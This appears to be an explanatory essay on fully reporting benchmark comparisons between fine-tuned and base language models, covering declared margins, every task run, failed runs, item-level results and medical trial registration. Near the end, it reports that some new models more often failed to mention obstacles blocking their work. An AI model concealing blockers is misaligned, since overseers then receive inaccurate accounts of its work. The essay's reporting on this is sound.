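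To claim a match on every task, the company would have to pass the test on all 20. It would not need to correct for multiple tests, because if the loss on any task were too large, that task would have at most a 5% chance of passing, and so the whole claim would too. But even if the models were equally good and each task had an 80% chance of passing, all 20 would pass only about 1% of the time, assuming independent results. If the company instead listed only the tasks that passed, it would need a correction.

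### Margins chosen after the results

One objection to equivalence tests is that any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. A developer who sees an interval from −3.6 to +0.4 can announce a match within 4 points, and readers can't tell whether the developer chose that margin before seeing the result. Even a small change in the margin can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five versions of a language-model design, in ten pairs, by how well they predicted text. Five of the pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in its measure of prediction error, and all ten were at 0.03.

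Singh's own audit had a related problem. Singh planned to use a margin of 2 points for every claim unless its source stated one, but for a time used the largest difference each source had reported instead. This raised the number of claims with too few items from one to five, and then to four after Singh excluded a claim for another reason. Singh later withdrew these figures because a measured result is not a tolerance that anyone had set. After Singh returned to the planned 2 points, one claim had too few items.

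A developer can remove most of this freedom by declaring the margin in a dated record before the test. If it didn't, it can at least say when it chose the margin. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools, adopted a margin of ±7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known. The paper discloses this, calls the analysis exploratory, and notes that nobody had independently established that 7 points was negligible. It also used 98% intervals instead of 90% to correct for making five equivalence claims.

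A declared margin can still be too generous, so readers also need the interval, which lets them apply their own margin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports the smallest margin at which each comparison would pass. It set a margin of ±5 points in advance and tested on 635 items. A system based on GPT-5.3-chat matched GPT-5.2 within that margin, but it matched Claude Opus 4.6 only at ±7. The paper calls the second result "near-parity" rather than a match.

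## What must a complete report contain?

A developer who declares the margin in advance can't adjust it to suit the result. Choosing the tasks, the average and the settings gives the developer the same kind of freedom, so a complete report has to record those decisions too. It also has to contain enough results for readers to redo the main calculations:

| What the report contains | Error it prevents |
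|---|---|
| The task list, main measure and margin, with the date on which the developer fixed them | Choosing tasks or averages because they favor the model |
| Every task the developer ran, and the number of tasks | Missing losses |
| Both models' scores on each task, the difference and its interval | Mistaking luck for a gain, or a small test for a match |
| The number of wins, ties and losses | An average that hides losses |
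| Excluded tasks, with the reason and both models' scores | Dropping faulty tasks only when they show a loss |
| Failed runs, and how the developer scored them | Missing answers that count against only one model |
| The settings for each model | Differences that come from the setup and not from the training |
| Both models' results on every item | Scoring mistakes that outsiders have no way to find |

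### A dated record before testing

The legal company's record could fit on one page. It would list the 20 tasks, the number of items in each, the main measure, the margin and the rule for excluding a faulty task. The company could publish the page or give it to an outside body that can confirm its date.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In one of its invented examples, before testing begins, a developer tells British and American government institutes which results would raise the model's risk level. The developer may change its interpretation later but must say so.

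Developers usually test a model repeatedly during training and may pick the final version partly for its scores on some of the tasks. The record should mark those tasks so that readers can give more weight to tasks the developer ran only at the end. If there is no record, the report should say that the developer chose the main measure after seeing the results.

The developer of a specialized model, such as one for legal work, may object that most general tests are irrelevant to its customers. It can address this in the record, for instance by making the average over the legal tasks its main measure. The other results then appear only in the table, but they still belong in the report because some lawyers will care about a loss in tool use, even if they don't care about one in competition mathematics.

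### Every task, including the awkward ones

Reporting a task that the developer has already run takes almost no extra work. Singh demonstrates this by reporting a single comparison between two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. The ordinary report consists of two scores, 74.28% and 73.70%. The fuller one, based on the same run, adds a margin of 2 points, a 95% interval from −2.24 to +1.34 points, the disagreement rate, and the fact that the test used 1,000 items when Singh's formula required 2,730.

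Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, especially when the model works as an agent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, mention three agent benchmarks with 2,294, 812 and 369 items, and put the cost of running them at thousands of dollars per model. They consider it rational to run only part of a benchmark, but they object to "silent subsetting", in which a paper doesn't say that it used only some of the items or how it chose them.

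A developer with a small budget can draw 200 items at random and say so. For full credit under STREAM, a report must give the size of the original test and explain how the developer chose the subset.

A report can list faulty and saturated tasks separately as exclusions, as long as it gives both models' scores on them. Readers can then add the tasks back and see whether the average changes. The same exclusion rule should apply to tasks where the fine-tuned model improved and tasks where it got worse.

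### Failed runs and settings

*QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), a blog post about fine-tuning a Qwen model as a coding agent, shows why these details matter. Its author tested the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 items that an agent solves by typing commands. Using Pi, a simple program for running agents, the author got these results:

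| Model | Passed | Failed | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38 | 51 | 0 |
| First fine-tuned version | 25 | 62 | 2 |
| Second fine-tuned version | 36 | 52 | 1 |

The post doesn't explain what happened to the three missing items. They can't change the ranking here, because the base model would still lead if both fine-tuned versions had passed all of their missing items. If more items were missing or the gap were smaller, a reader would need to know whether the program had crashed or the model had failed.

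Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend counting failures by cause, such as refusals, endless loops, time-outs and faults in the test environment. The developer should also report whether it reran failed items, and whether it did this for both models.

The Qwen post discloses that the second fine-tuned version had one hour per item while the base model had three. The difference of two items could therefore come from the time limit, or from chance, since each model ran only once.

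The post also includes results from another agent program, OpenHands, where a version fine-tuned for it passed 31 items and the base model passed 22. If the post had included only that comparison, readers would have seen a gain of 10 points and no losses.

Evaluation settings can affect a score more than the change a developer wants to measure. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from a model's existing output, the model's score on school mathematics rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

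Two models can also tie on one version of a test and differ on another. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its earlier o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one answer. When the test's makers ran a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

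Many papers leave out such details. Moghadasi and Ghaderi started their audit after they found two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified and couldn't tell which to cite. They graded the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks from 0 to 1 on how fully each paper described its tests. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older kinds of test averaged 0.66.

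None of the eight agent papers reported what the tests cost to run or fully identified the software environment. One person graded the papers in a single pass, so another auditor might give somewhat different scores.

### Results on every item

Item-level results let outsiders run paired tests and look for mistakes that averages hide. Batzner and colleagues reran some public benchmarks and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, they found that the official run and their own had used different items, although both followed the same recipe.

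A developer that isn't allowed to publish the questions, or worries that they will end up in later models' training data, can still publish an ID for each question and whether each model got it right. That is enough to run McNemar's test and calculate the disagreement rate.

Singh had a similar problem in the audit of equivalence claims, because some sources did not permit republication. Singh released each source's web address and version, a digital fingerprint of the file and a program for retrieving it.

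Reporting tests of hazardous capabilities needs more care, because even describing the questions could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to withhold sensitive details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the report. In one of their examples, the developer says that it tested 12 threat scenarios that it can't describe in detail, so readers at least know that the tests exist and how many there were.

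### The legal company's table in full

Suppose that the legal company had fixed its list of 20 tasks before testing. Suppose also that it had named two main measures, the average over the four legal tasks and the average over the other 16. Its complete table would look like this, with 200 items in each task:

| Task | Base model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) | Items gained / lost |
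|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract questions | 61.0 | 66.0 | +5.0 | +0.2 to +9.8 | 17 / 7 |
| Clause classification | 72.5 | 76.0 | +3.5 | −1.4 to +8.4 | 16 / 9 |
| Statute lookup | 58.0 | 60.5 | +2.5 | −2.2 to +7.2 | 14 / 9 |
| Summaries of rulings | 49.0 | 51.0 | +2.0 | −2.8 to +6.8 | 14 / 10 |
| **Average of 4 legal tasks** | **60.13** | **63.38** | **+3.25** | **+0.9 to +5.6** | **61 / 35** |
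| Reading comprehension | 78.5 | 80.0 | +1.5 | −3.4 to +6.4 | 14 / 11 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.0 | +1.0 | −3.8 to +5.8 | 13 / 11 |
| Instruction following | 77.0 | 77.5 | +0.5 | −4.2 to +5.2 | 12 / 11 |
| General knowledge | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | −4.8 to +4.8 | 12 / 12 |
| Translation | 62.0 | 61.5 | −0.5 | −5.4 to +4.4 | 12 / 13 |
| Common sense | 72.0 | 71.0 | −1.0 | −5.8 to +3.8 | 11 / 13 |
| History | 68.5 | 67.0 | −1.5 | −6.2 to +3.2 | 10 / 13 |
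| Biology | 64.5 | 62.5 | −2.0 | −6.8 to +2.8 | 10 / 14 |
| Physics | 57.0 | 55.0 | −2.0 | −6.8 to +2.8 | 10 / 14 |
| Reading of tables | 63.5 | 61.0 | −2.5 | −7.4 to +2.4 | 10 / 15 |
| Search in long documents | 71.0 | 68.0 | −3.0 | −7.8 to +1.8 | 9 / 15 |
| School arithmetic | 82.5 | 79.0 | −3.5 | −8.2 to +1.2 | 8 / 15 |
| Writing short programs | 59.0 | 55.0 | −4.0 | −8.8 to +0.8 | 8 / 16 |
| Repairing programs | 41.5 | 37.0 | −4.5 | −9.4 to +0.4 | 8 / 17 |
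| Competition mathematics | 46.0 | 41.0 | −5.0 | −9.8 to −0.2 | 7 / 17 |
| Multi-step use of tools | 52.5 | 46.0 | −6.5 | −11.1 to −1.9 | 5 / 18 |
| **Average of 16 other tasks** | **63.72** | **61.66** | **−2.06** | **−3.3 to −0.9** | **159 / 225** |
| **Average of all 20** | **63.00** | **62.00** | **−1.00** | **−2.1 to +0.1** | **220 / 260** |

Notes below the table would add that the model won on seven tasks, tied on one and lost on twelve, that the company excluded no tasks, and that both models answered every item. The company could then summarize the results in two sentences:

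> On the four legal tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 3.3 points higher than its base model on average (95% interval +0.9 to +5.6). On the other 16 tasks it scored 2.1 points lower (−3.3 to −0.9), with the largest losses in tool use and competition mathematics.

This is fairer to the model than the overall average of −1.0, which hides a real improvement at legal work. The complete table also supports a stronger claim about legal work than the selective one did. None of the seven printed gains was large enough to count as real after the correction for selection, but the legal average is, because the company chose to group those four tasks before seeing the results. If it had grouped them afterward, the interval would be too favorable.

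The results for individual tasks are less certain. Three of the 20 intervals exclude zero, and about one would do so by chance alone. None of the differences remains significant after correcting for 20 tests. Each task also has too few items to establish that the two models match within 2 points.

A developer that doesn't want to print all 20 rows in an announcement can print a shorter table, if it states how it chose the rows and links to the full table. For example, the caption could be "the four legal tasks, which we chose before testing". The original eight rows would need the caption "the 8 of our 20 tasks on which the new model did not score lower".

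### What existing standards require

A developer could follow Singh's five-line standard and still publish a selective table. For each comparison, the standard requires a margin declared in advance, a paired test, the disagreement rate next to the difference, the number of items used and the number required, and the item-level results. These requirements improve the reporting of each published comparison, but the standard doesn't require a list of all the tasks the developer ran, so it doesn't reveal which were left out.

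The STREAM standard has 28 criteria, and most of them apply separately to each test in a report. A developer gets credit only for information in the report itself. If it ran a test under other important conditions, such as with and without safeguards, it has to report those results too, and if it didn't, it has to say so. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that this may help prevent cherry-picking. But a developer could still leave out a whole test, because no criterion requires a list of all the tests it ran.

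Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. One of those seven requires the developer to say what results would have changed its conclusion. Without that, readers can't tell whether a bad result would have mattered.

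Some of the gaps would be easy to close. For the virology test, Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the other two reports gave human scores but no intervals. Reed and colleagues looked only at tests the reports included, so their audit can't show whether the companies left out others.

Shared formats for results make it harder to withdraw a bad score, but they don't force anyone to submit one. In Every Eval Ever, the repository that Batzner and colleagues describe, each run has its own record. The maintainers keep conflicting results side by side and correct mistakes openly instead of overwriting them. But participation is voluntary, and the repository accepts incomplete records and doesn't require item-level results. On average across the collection's 31 formats, only 23% of records give the temperature.

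Such a collection partly answers the objection about cost. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting repeated runs or the extra expense of testing agents. When developers publish their results, others don't have to pay for the same tests again.

Official guidance is also voluntary, so it can't oblige developers to report the tasks where a fine-tuned model does worse than its base model. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), the international guidance that recommends preregistration, doesn't cover how to interpret the results, which is where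 a selective table misleads readers.

None of these standards requires a developer to account for every task. Adding a sentence such as "We ran 20 tasks, and this table includes all of them" would largely fix this, because a developer could then hide a task only by lying.

### What medicine learned from registration

Medical researchers have much stricter rules. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for clinical trials, as a precedent for their own standard. Under CONSORT, researchers must define their planned outcomes, explain any changes after the trial began, and give results for every main and secondary outcome. Since 2005, the leading medical journals have also had a policy of publishing new trials only if the researchers registered them publicly before enrolling the first patient.

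There is some evidence that registration changed what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials on heart disease and its risk factors, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year the main US register opened, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 (8%) of the 25 published later.

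Researchers who must name their main outcome in advance can't switch to a more flattering one without leaving a trace, which would explain a fall like this. But other things changed over the same decades. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, for example, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

Registration has not ended selective reporting. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their original plans. On average, the trial reports correctly included 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. A public plan lets readers detect omissions, but someone still has to compare it with the report, and editors have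 to act on any discrepancies.

Registration would be easier to evade for language models than for drugs. A drug trial takes years, but a developer can run 20 tasks in an afternoon and write the plan the next morning. The date on a plan therefore proves little unless the developer could not have tested the model on those tasks earlier. An outside tester could prevent early testing by keeping the test items private until the developer has filed its plan, or by writing new items after that.

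### Developers who print their losses

The strongest practical objection to complete reporting is commercial, because a developer that reports the tasks where fine-tuning lowered its model's score looks worse than a rival that omits them. Medical journals reduced this problem by requiring all researchers to register their trials, so that no one was put at a disadvantage by registering first. Conferences, model-hosting websites and large customers could likewise require every developer to state how many tasks it ran.

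Some developers have published losses without such a rule. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 they fine-tuned on people's preferences between answers. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

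The paper also reported that fine-tuning had lowered scores on public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and found that mixing some of the original pre-training into the fine-tuning recovered much of the loss. The improved model beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test, but the paper reported that it was still behind on two reading tests and on translation. Disclosing these losses didn't weaken the paper's main claim, and it gave other researchers a problem to work on.

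In November 2026, OpenAI's customer announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models did about as well on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

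OpenAI also said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section called "Blocker Deception".

Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses only in the model card. OpenAI reported its two losses in the announcement, along with a partial remedy, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to switch. But readers can't tell whether there were only two losses without the full list of tests and both models' results on each.
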